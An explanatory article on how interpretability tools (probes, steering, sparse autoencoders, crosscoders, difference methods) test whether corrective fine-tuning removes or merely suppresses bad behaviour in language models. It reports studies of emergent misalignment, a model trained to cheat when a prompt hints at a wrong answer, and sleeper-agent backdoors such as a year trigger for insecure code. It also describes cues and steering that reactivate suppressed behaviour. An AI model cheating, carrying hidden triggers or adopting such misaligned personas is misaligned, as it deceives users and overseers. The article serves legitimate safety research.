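# What interpretability shows about how corrective fine-tuning changes the inside of language models

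## Corrective fine-tuning and what it could do inside a model

Corrective fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model to stop an unwanted behaviour, such as insulting users, giving dangerous advice or cheating on a task. Developers usually judge it by running the same test prompts before and after and counting the bad answers. That count can fall to zero because training destroyed the part of the network that produced the behaviour, or because it left that part intact and only stopped ordinary prompts from activating it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has tools to distinguish these cases. The difference matters because an intact part might become active again, for instance when a prompt resembles the original bad training data or after someone fine-tunes the model further for an unrelated purpose.

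### How developers correct a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of each possible next token. The simplest way to change those probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers pair many prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make every token of those answers more probable.

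Preference training works from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) counts among the earliest and most influential methods of its kind, people mark which answers they prefer and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give its loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, which for one pair of answers is

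−log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to the preferred answer, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as P grows relative to N.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes SFT as the most common method at first and DPO and GRPO as the later standard. Developers also use the methods in sequence. The textbook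 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents them as stages that start with supervised training on instructions.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied SFT and GRPO to the same fault. They first made a model organism, a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it, by training the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contained a hint naming a wrong option (say, that a senior researcher vouches for E), the model usually chose that option. Among questions that it got right without a hint, the hint changed 70.3% of its answers to the wrong option, up from 26.1% before this training.

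For SFT, He and colleagues supplied sound reasoning and the true answer for 1,000 questions with hints, and the rate fell to 5.9%. For GRPO, they had the model write four answers per question and gave +1 for the true option and −1 for the planted one, and the rate fell to 6.6%. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone failed. The rate stayed at 74.8%, and accuracy on questions without hints dropped to 25.1%. A short round of SFT beforehand prevented this. They explain that GRPO compares answers within a group, so the model learns little unless some of the sampled answers are already good.

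All these objectives depend on the model's text and the probabilities it gives to text, so any internal change that yields the right text will satisfy them. Reinforcement learning methods also commonly add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which favours small changes over thorough ones. The training objective therefore does not determine what happens to the mechanisms behind the behaviour, and researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out.

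### Directions, probes and steering

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. For each token a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers), and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some details, a layer turns the vector x into

x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

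The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, consists of simple units. Each unit measures how far x′ points in some direction and, if the result is large enough, adds its own fixed vector, scaled in proportion to that result. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, including this vector.

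Much interpretability work assumes that a recognisable concept or trait corresponds to a direction in this space, called a feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which a combination of concepts is the sum of their vectors, and the intensity of a concept is the length of its vector. The paper also cites evidence that some concepts in some models do not fit this scheme, so it is a working assumption that holds often enough to be useful. A network can probably hold more features than its vector has dimensions, provided few are active at once. The directions then overlap, and changing one may disturb others. Researchers can find candidate directions with learned dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, or by training a probe.

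A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Lee and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 medium's last layer using a collection of 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. This shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

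Steering tests for such a connection by adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction in the activations while the model runs, then observing how the text changes. Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction from the residual stream on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The direction therefore affects toxic output. Steering shows how the rest of the network responds to a direction, but because the experimenter imposes the change, it doesn't show whether the model would ever activate that direction so strongly on its own.

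### A unit with a threshold

A single unit is enough to show how the same output can come from different internals. Suppose the unit adds

w × max(0, s − b)

to the score of a harmful answer, and that a higher score makes the answer likelier. Here s is the strength of some feature in the residual stream, b is a threshold, and w is the strength of the unit's effect. With s = 3, b = 1 and w = 2, the unit adds 2 × (3 − 1) = 4.

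Corrective training could stop the unit from adding anything by setting w to 0, or by leaving w alone and raising the threshold b to 3, since 3 − 3 = 0. The two corrected models would answer this prompt identically. If s rises to 5, however, the unit with w = 0 still adds 0, while the unit with the raised threshold adds 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, as much as before the correction.

The threshold might also depend on context. For example, b could be 3 normally but 1 whenever the prompt contains a certain cue. If s is always 3, the unit adds 0 to the harmful score without the cue and 4 with it.

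Training could also leave the unit unchanged, with w = 2 and b = 1, and change the earlier layers so that the same prompt now produces s = 1. The unit again adds 0. If an experimenter sets s to 5, the unit adds 8, just as it would have before the correction. But steering usually adds to s rather than setting it. Adding 2 raises s from 1 to 3 in this model, and the unit adds 4. In the model with the raised threshold, adding 2 raises s from 3 to 5, and the unit also adds 4. So steering can show that something survived without showing how training suppressed it. To find that out, an experimenter has to measure s on ordinary prompts and check whether it fell.

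We have reason to expect training to stop before w reaches 0. The derivative of the unit's output with respect to w is max(0, s − b), which is zero on our prompt once the threshold b has risen to 3. The derivative with respect to b is then zero too, so more training on the same prompt changes neither w nor b.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a small network that compresses 16 features into 4 internal numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 16. They then trained it to stop outputting one feature, B, while still outputting the other 15. In 100 of their networks, B lay on the same axis as another feature, A, but pointed the opposite way, so erasing the axis would have erased A too. They kept the internal representation fixed and trained only the output stage. Afterwards, B's output ranked a random input with B above a random input without it 50.5% of the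 time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Restoring a single number, B's threshold, to its earlier value raised this to 81.5%.

The recovery was partial. The restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, at a cut-off that allowed about 1% false alarms. The recovery also depended on freezing the representation, which guaranteed that information about B survived. When Samanta and colleagues let the representation learn at the same rate as the output stage, restoring the threshold achieved nothing (50.1%).

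Samanta and colleagues also found that a failed probe is weak evidence of deletion. In networks where further training on the other 15 outputs had shrunk B's internal contribution to almost nothing, a linear probe scored 50.8% on the same measure, while a more flexible classifier scored 71.8%. Adding a modest amount of noise lowered the flexible classifier's score to 50.6%, so little of what remained was robust. They do not claim that large language models behave the same way, but the same reasoning applies, because neither a silent output nor a failed linear probe proves that a representation is gone.

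### Removal, suppression, bypass and gating

Removal means the model can no longer produce the behaviour through the representation, even if someone forces its activation up. The unit with w = 0 is an example. Suppression means the representation is less active on ordinary inputs but still causes the behaviour when activated. The raised threshold is a simple example, if we treat the unit as the representation.

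Bypass is suppression in which earlier layers change so that inputs no longer activate an intact component. The term comes from Lee and colleagues, who concluded that the toxic capabilities of their corrected GPT-2 were "not removed, but rather bypassed". Gating is suppression that depends on context, so some inputs still activate the representation. The categories overlap, since a model can use a bypass to gate a behaviour. Real cases may also be mixed, with a representation partly weakened and the rest suppressed.

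The table sets out what each would lead one to expect. "Suppression" there means suppression that holds in every context.

| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a cue from the bad training data | Direction added by hand | Relearning from bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Harmless | Harmless | Behaviour stays away | About as slow as the first learning |
| Suppression | Harmless | Harmless | Behaviour returns | Faster than the first learning |
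| Bypass | Harmless | Harmless, unless the cue makes earlier layers activate the component | Behaviour returns | Faster, since the component is still there |
| Gating | Harmless | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns, even without the cue | Faster, most of all with the cue |

Ordinary prompts are what most safety evaluations use, and they do not separate the rows at all.

The cue test is easy to run because it needs no access to the model's internals. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used it on models that had been trained on insecure Python code and then given corrective training. They asked ordinary questions but told the model to put its answer in a template shaped like a Python string. If the model gives harmful answers to such a prompt, the correction was incomplete. Harmless answers are much weaker evidence that the correction was complete, because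 the experimenter may have tried the wrong cue.

Adding the direction by hand is the test closest to the definitions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) proposes measuring the smallest dose that brings the behaviour back and how steeply the behaviour grows with the dose after that. True removal should require a larger dose and give a flatter response. In the toy unit, the slope is w, and the response begins at a dose of b − s whenever the threshold is above s. A large enough push in any direction disrupts a network, so Nadaf also injected random vectors of the same length as a control. A rise in output may not mean that a feature has been revived. When Samanta and colleagues tried to revive feature B by taking the absolute value of the score behind its output, the output rose most on inputs that did not contain B.

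Relearning speed is the least precise of the four tests. A model that still has the representation only needs to switch it back on, so it should relearn faster than a model that has to rebuild it. The toy unit doesn't show this difference, because moving w from 0 back to 2 is the same distance as moving b from 3 back to 1. The difference is expected in real models because their representations involve many more parameters. In GPT-2 medium, w would stand for the 1,024 outgoing weights of one MLP unit, while b would still be a single number.

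There is some direct evidence that earlier training can leave a trace that hardly shows in a model's current answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "Rehearsal Priming Effect", in which a safety-trained model whose safe behaviour has been weakened by later fine-tuning regains that behaviour much faster than it first learned it. Experiments on sentiment and on emergent misalignment showed the same pattern.

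The cheating models show how hard such results are to interpret. After SFT had corrected a cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B, He and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples of cheating, and the rate at which hints flipped its answers rose from 5.9% to 35.5%. It is not clear that the corrected model learned to cheat any faster the second time, because the original cheating model had reached 70.3% with a training set of 2,000 examples. A better test would compare the corrected model with one that had never cheated, trained on the same data for equally long.

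He and colleagues also trained the corrected model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, and the rate at which it followed hints rose to 11.1%. Because those examples did not teach cheating, the rise could be a sign that the planted habit survived correction. But the original model had followed hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, so the corrected model may have been drifting back towards that rate. A low rate straight after correction may not last, and counts of answers cannot show whether the planted habit survived inside the model.

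### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course, so the code alone could not explain it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced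 the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and with reinforcement learning as well as SFT. When asked for quick ways to make money, one of their models, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

The effect is also easy to reverse, at least on the surface, by fine-tuning the misaligned model on benign data, which researchers call re-alignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0%.

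The 120 examples are unlikely to have dismantled whatever produced the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also found that they could make the original GPT-4o misaligned, before any bad fine-tuning, just by steering it along one of the "persona" directions they had identified. If the bad data mainly strengthened something the model already contained, undoing the effect of that data would not remove it. A re-aligned model is therefore best compared with the original GPT-4o, by measuring whether the direction's activity has returned fully to its original level.

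## How a model is compared before and after fine-tuning

To show that a direction has become less active, researchers have to find it and measure its strength on the same scale in both models. They call this comparison model diffing. Most model diffing methods build on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

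### The sparse autoencoder

Let h be the residual stream vector at one layer for one token. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers, z, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of h from that list. Each entry in the list is a latent. Latent i has a fixed direction, which is column i of the matrix W_dec, and an activation z_i on each token, which is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In the simplest SAEs it just replaces negative numbers with zero, and researchers train the network to minimise

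‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

averaged over many tokens. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, so training favours explanations that use few latents. It could also lower the penalty by shrinking every z_i and lengthening the columns of W_dec to compensate, which would make nothing sparser, so researchers usually fix each column's length at 1.

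The penalty shrinks the latents' values, so they understate how strongly a concept is present. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length a to h, and a single latent, with value z, points in exactly that direction. Training then minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 3 gives a latent value of 2.5, and a concept of strength 0.4 gives 0. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes several sparsity rules that avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries for each token and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, so a complicated token can use more than k latents and a simple one fewer. Neither rule penalises the size of the entries it keeps.

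Researchers name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the name is a guess about what it represents. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on the word "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent.

Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 several times from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. On average, 47 of the top 50 latents in one run had no match in another. They traced the problem to a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variance in the activations, because each run reconstructs that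 direction from a different set of latents. The same direction inflates the usual quality score. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Activations can therefore be compared between two models only if the same dictionary is used for both.

### One fixed dictionary for both models

The simplest method does exactly that. Researchers train an SAE on the original model, run the same prompts through both models, and compute for each latent

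Δ_i = mean z_i(after) − mean z_i(before)

where the means run over the tokens of all the prompts. Wang and colleagues, who used the method on GPT-4o, ranked 2.1 million latents by this difference and steered with the top 1,000. They kept latents that increased misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the misaligned ones. Only then did they look at the texts that activated them. The ranking produces candidates, and the steering supplies the causal evidence.

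*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which applies published SAEs to a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model, argues for keeping the SAEs fixed because any change in a latent's output must then come from the model. That is right, but a latent's output can fall because a feature has changed direction, even if the feature has not weakened. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 4 along a latent's direction, and the latent subtracts a threshold of 1, so that z = 3. If fine-tuning rotates the vector by 60 degrees, its component along the old direction is 4 × cos 60° = 2, and z falls to 1. The feature is as strong as before, and if later layers have adapted to the new direction, its effect on the model's output may be too.

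A latent can also rise simply because the fine-tuning data covers its topic. Training on medical advice, good or bad, will probably strengthen latents for medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with a model fine-tuned on benign data from the same domain, so that shifts due to the domain cancel. It treats the 200 latents that rise most as possible causes of misalignment, and the 200 that fall most as candidates for reversing it by steering. A study of correction could use a similar control by fine-tuning the original model on the corrective data too and checking which of its latents change.

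Average activations hide changes that depend on context. A latent with an activation of 10 on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.2, or 0 if none of the prompts contains the cue that triggers it. A behaviour that still occurs when the cue is present would then look as if fine-tuning had removed it. The prompt set therefore has to include the contexts in which the behaviour might return.

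The method's best-known limitation is that a dictionary fixed before fine-tuning has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates. Part of the new feature's vector will overlap with existing latents and be attributed to them, and the rest will end up in the reconstruction error. In a corrected model, the missing feature could be the one that suppresses the old behaviour. Wang and colleagues expected this to be a minor problem because their fine-tuning was brief, and suggested that longer training might require other tools.

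### Fine-tuning the dictionary itself

One way to let the dictionary follow the model is to continue training it. In 2024 Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from the AI company Anthropic, began with an SAE trained on an original model reading ordinary text. They then took it to the same end point, the fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning data, by two routes:

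- **Data first:** they trained the SAE further on the original model reading the new data, and then switched to the fine-tuned model.
- **Model first:** they trained it further on the fine-tuned model reading ordinary text, and then switched to the new data.

A latent keeps the same number throughout, so researchers can use cosine similarity to compare its direction before and after each step. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The last step of each route is the most informative. On the data-first route, a latent that changes only because the text is unfamiliar will do so before the model changes, so its direction should stay the same in the last step. A latent that rotates in the last step of both routes depends on the new model and the new data together.

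Bricken and colleagues tried this on sleeper agents, models with a planted behaviour that a trigger sets off, and examined the latents whose similarity fell below 0.7 in both last steps. They also ran a control that used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Another language model, asked to flag latents related to the planted behaviour, flagged 17% of the low-similarity latents in the control and 12% with the real sleeper agent. Steering with latents from the control never produced the behaviour, which distinguished the control from the real sleeper agent. They conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that the latents it identifies need causal tests.

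They also warn that the whole representation may drift during fine-tuning, rotating many latents without any important change in what the model does. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It is also less suited to studying corrected models, because it measures a latent's direction but not how active the latent is. If correction made a feature less active without changing its direction, the cosine similarity could stay close to 1.

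### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning one dictionary from both models at once. A crosscoder reads the activations of models A and B on the same token and computes a single list of latent activations f_j. Each latent has two directions, a_j for model A and b_j for model B, and the reconstructions (leaving out constant terms) are

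ĥ_A = Σ f_j a_j and ĥ_B = Σ f_j b_j

In the original version, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus the penalty λ Σ f_j (‖a_j‖ + ‖b_j‖). Researchers then compare ‖a_j‖ and ‖b_j‖, the lengths of each latent's two directions. If the lengths are similar, they class the latent as shared. If one is close to zero, they class the latent as exclusive to the other model. Because the crosscoder is trained on both models, it can learn a feature that fine-tuning created.

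However, the penalty can produce exclusive latents where no exclusive feature exists. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this happens. One, Complete Shrinkage, follows from the arithmetic given above for the SAE. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in a misaligned model and 0.4 in the corrected one, with λ = 1. The loss is lowest when the crosscoder reconstructs 2.5 units of the concept in the misaligned model and none in the corrected one, so the concept appears exclusive to the misaligned model. A researcher who accepted this result would report that fine-tuning had removed the concept when it had only suppressed it.

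The other, Latent Decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same whether or not the models share a latent. It is 2λf for one shared latent whose two directions both have length 1, and also 2λf for two exclusive latents, one per model, each of length 1. The crosscoder may therefore represent a concept that both models contain as two latents, each of which looks unique to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

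Their test for both errors, Latent Scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j b_j − h_base‖²

Here b_j is the latent's direction in the chat model, and the sum runs over many inputs. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat. A ratio β_base/β_chat near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the crosscoder with the L1 penalty failed the test.

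A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided the problem. It puts no direct penalty on the lengths of the directions, and because only a limited number of latents can be active, using two for one concept is wasteful. Minder and colleagues checked this causally by adding latents' contributions to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder that the length comparison ranked as most chat-specific. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder the same ranking was useless. Later work has adopted BatchTopK, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which cites the artefact as its reason.

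Even a good crosscoder captures only part of the difference between two models. Across full answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat behaviour as the part it reconstructed. Minder and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether chat training created a latent or changed where an existing one is active.

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported another difficulty in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret because they responded to unrelated kinds of text. The researchers think this happens because features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of a comparable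 exclusive feature. When space is short, an exclusive feature is learned only if it covers several things at once. In synthetic data with known features, the effect appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, and disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450. Real models probably contain far more features than any dictionary can hold. Most exclusive latents became interpretable when the researchers designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as always shared and gave those a much lower penalty.

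In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In synthetic tests, this recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but it generally also produced more false ones. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false alarm. It is less worthwhile for deciding whether corrective fine-tuning removed a feature, because a false exclusive feature makes suppression look like removal.

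Any crosscoder of this design handles gating poorly because f_j has the same value for both models, so a latent's contributions to the two models have the same ratio on every input. Suppose a feature is active in both models when a cue is present, but only in the misaligned model when the cue is absent. The crosscoder needs at least two latents to describe this feature, and one of them will look exclusive to the misaligned model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found something similar in synthetic data, where features that both models contained, but that were seldom active in both at once, appeared exclusive to one model.

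### Learning from the difference

Narrow fine-tuning changes little of what a model computes, so a dictionary trained to reconstruct whole activations may use its capacity on what stayed the same. Another option is to subtract the two models' activations on each token, which cancels everything they have in common, and train an ordinary SAE on the difference, h_after − h_before.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared such difference SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. He trained it to write database code that is open to attack if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. He did this once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and leaves the rest frozen. He then looked for the single latent that best detected the trigger, using the score

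F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines precision (how many of the inputs that activate the latent contain the trigger) with recall (how many of the triggered inputs activate it). The table gives the best latent's score at four of the model's 32 layers.

| | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder, all weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
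| Difference SAE, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference SAE, all weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The highest possible F1 in this test was 0.400, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, while 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. A perfect latent would be active only on inputs with the trigger, but on just a quarter of them, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The difference SAEs reached this maximum even though the difference between the models made up only about 0.6% to 5% of the variance in the activations.

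The result is weaker evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar tested only the L1 kind, whose flaws were already known, on one small model with one backdoor. He notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap. The score measures whether a latent detects the trigger, not whether it causes the unsafe code.

The difference SAE can find what correction changed, but it can't show how much of a feature is left, which is important to know about a corrected model. Subtraction discards this information. For example, a feature that falls from 5 to 2 and one that falls from 3 to 0 both leave a difference of −3.

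The Delta-Crosscoder keeps both models' activations and adds the difference as a separate training target. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, start from a BatchTopK crosscoder and set aside 20% of its latents as shared. To the usual reconstruction error they add

‖(h_after − h_before) − (W_after − W_before) z_Δ‖²

where W_after and W_before hold the latents' directions in the two models, and z_Δ contains only the activations of the other 80%. The shared latents can help to reconstruct each model but cannot account for the difference between them. To make small differences easier to detect, the researchers also have the original model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, and then run every answer through both models.

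Kassem and colleagues tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including emergently misaligned ones and some trained to believe false facts. They counted a success when steering with one of the top latents changed the model's behaviour and the texts that most activated that latent matched the fine-tuning. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four, although the paper's list for one BatchTopK setting names five. So BatchTopK prevents latents from falsely appearing exclusive to one model, but it does not ensure that any latent represents a narrow change. To check whether the Delta-Crosscoder produces false differences, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself. On a scale where 0.5 means that a latent's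 direction is equally long in both models, every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

The method's weakest result was for a model that had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. Steering had inconsistent effects on general prompts, and in the original model it produced mentions of all kinds of animals. The method may work less well on a diffuse preference than on a planted fact.

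### What counts as evidence about a corrected model

A fixed SAE's dictionary consists of the SAE's own weights, which don't change when the language model is corrected. The latent for a harmful persona would remain in the dictionary even if every weight in the language model were randomized, so its presence is no evidence that the corrected model retains anything of the persona. A latent in a crosscoder is only slightly better evidence, because it shows only that a direction helped reconstruct the activations of at least one of the two models. Failing to find the latent in a new SAE trained on the corrected model wouldn't show that the persona is gone either, because dictionaries vary so much between training runs.

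The latent's activation depends on what the corrected model computes, so it is informative. Suppose its mean on a set of prompts is 0.2 in the original model, 3.0 in the misaligned model and 0.5 in the corrected model. Correction has reversed 2.5 of the 2.8 units that the bad training added, leaving the mean 0.3 above its original value. Comparing only the misaligned and corrected models would show the drop of 2.5 but not the remaining 0.3.

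A latent's causal effect is also informative, but it has to be compared with the effect in the original model. In the emergently misaligned models, Kassem and colleagues found a latent that ranked among the most specific to the fine-tuned model, yet adding its direction to the original model also produced misaligned answers, as Wang and colleagues had found with GPT-4o. A corrected model that had returned exactly to its original state would therefore still give misaligned answers when the direction was added. To show that correction removed something the original model had, a study must find that adding the direction at the same strength has less effect in the corrected model than in the original.

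A latent should also be set to a value that a model would produce by itself. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), a study of image generators from which developers had tried to erase a concept, uses a fixed SAE dictionary to read a latent's activation in the original model and writes that value into the edited one. The dictionary needn't be very accurate, because the method doesn't change whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In one check, the concept came back just as well when the dictionary explained 47% of the variance as when it explained 78%.

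If steering at such a strength does not bring the behaviour back, fine-tuning may have removed the representation, or it may have rotated it so that the old direction no longer matches. Researchers can test the second possibility by estimating the direction again from the corrected model's activations and steering with the new estimate.

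## GPT-2 trained to be less toxic

The claim that corrective fine-tuning leaves the bad representation in place comes largely from one experiment. In 2024 Lee and colleagues located weights in GPT-2 medium that promote insults and swearwords, then trained the model with DPO to be less toxic. Training left those weights practically unchanged, and amplifying a few of them brought the toxicity back. Later researchers agree that the weights survive DPO, but dispute that the model became less toxic because it stopped activating them.

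### Key and value vectors

Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers has an MLP with 4,096 units, which many papers call neurons. The direction that activates unit i is its key vector, k_i, and the vector it adds to the residual stream is its value vector, v_i. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP's output is

MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = σ(k_i · x)

Here k_i · x is the dot product of the key with the residual stream x, and σ is the GELU function. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into negative numbers close to 0. For example, 3 becomes 2.996, −1 becomes −0.16 and −5 becomes almost 0.

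A value vector is a fixed set of weights, so researchers can tell which words it promotes without running any text through the model. GPT-2 scores each word w by the dot product of the final residual stream with the word's vector e_w, and the word's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If later layers don't interfere, adding m_i v_i to the residual stream multiplies this exponential by exp(m_i e_w · v_i), which is about 7.4 when m_i = 2 and e_w · v_i = 1.

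Lee and colleagues looked for toxic units by comparing the value vector of each of the model's 98,304 units with the direction of their toxicity probe. They kept the 128 units with the highest cosine similarity. The closest match, unit 770 in layer 19, promotes swearwords along with "garbage" and "trash". Unit 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

Subtracting unit 770's value vector from the residual stream at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. This is only weak evidence about unit 770, because the subtraction also cancels what other parts of the network have written in that direction.

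### What DPO changed

Lee and colleagues built the training data by prompting GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own most likely text. They produced the rejected one by using the same probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic text. They made 24,576 such pairs, and training converged after about 6,000. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

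Every parameter in the corrected model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001. These figures also hold for the toxic units' keys and values, so DPO did not dismantle those units. The result reveals little else about them, because a short training run with a very low learning rate barely moved any weight.

However, the most toxic units had lower average activations after DPO on the 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Their keys were the same, so the residual stream reaching them must have been different. At layer 19, the two models' residual streams differed by a fairly consistent shift, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. This shift moved inputs out of the region where unit 770 is active.

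The offset comes from the value vectors of earlier layers. Surprisingly, most of these had moved in the direction opposite to the offset. Most of GPT-2's units are inactive on any given token, and GELU gives inactive units small negative activations, so a change in their value vectors reaches the residual stream with its sign reversed. For example, if a unit's activation is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.01 along the offset's direction, the change adds (−0.1) × (−0.01) = +0.001 to the offset. A thousand such units together add 1, although no single weight has changed much.

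This is what Lee and colleagues mean by bypass. They suspect that the changes are small and widespread because training penalized the model for drifting from the original. Fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, which usually has no such penalty, had produced changes concentrated in late layers.

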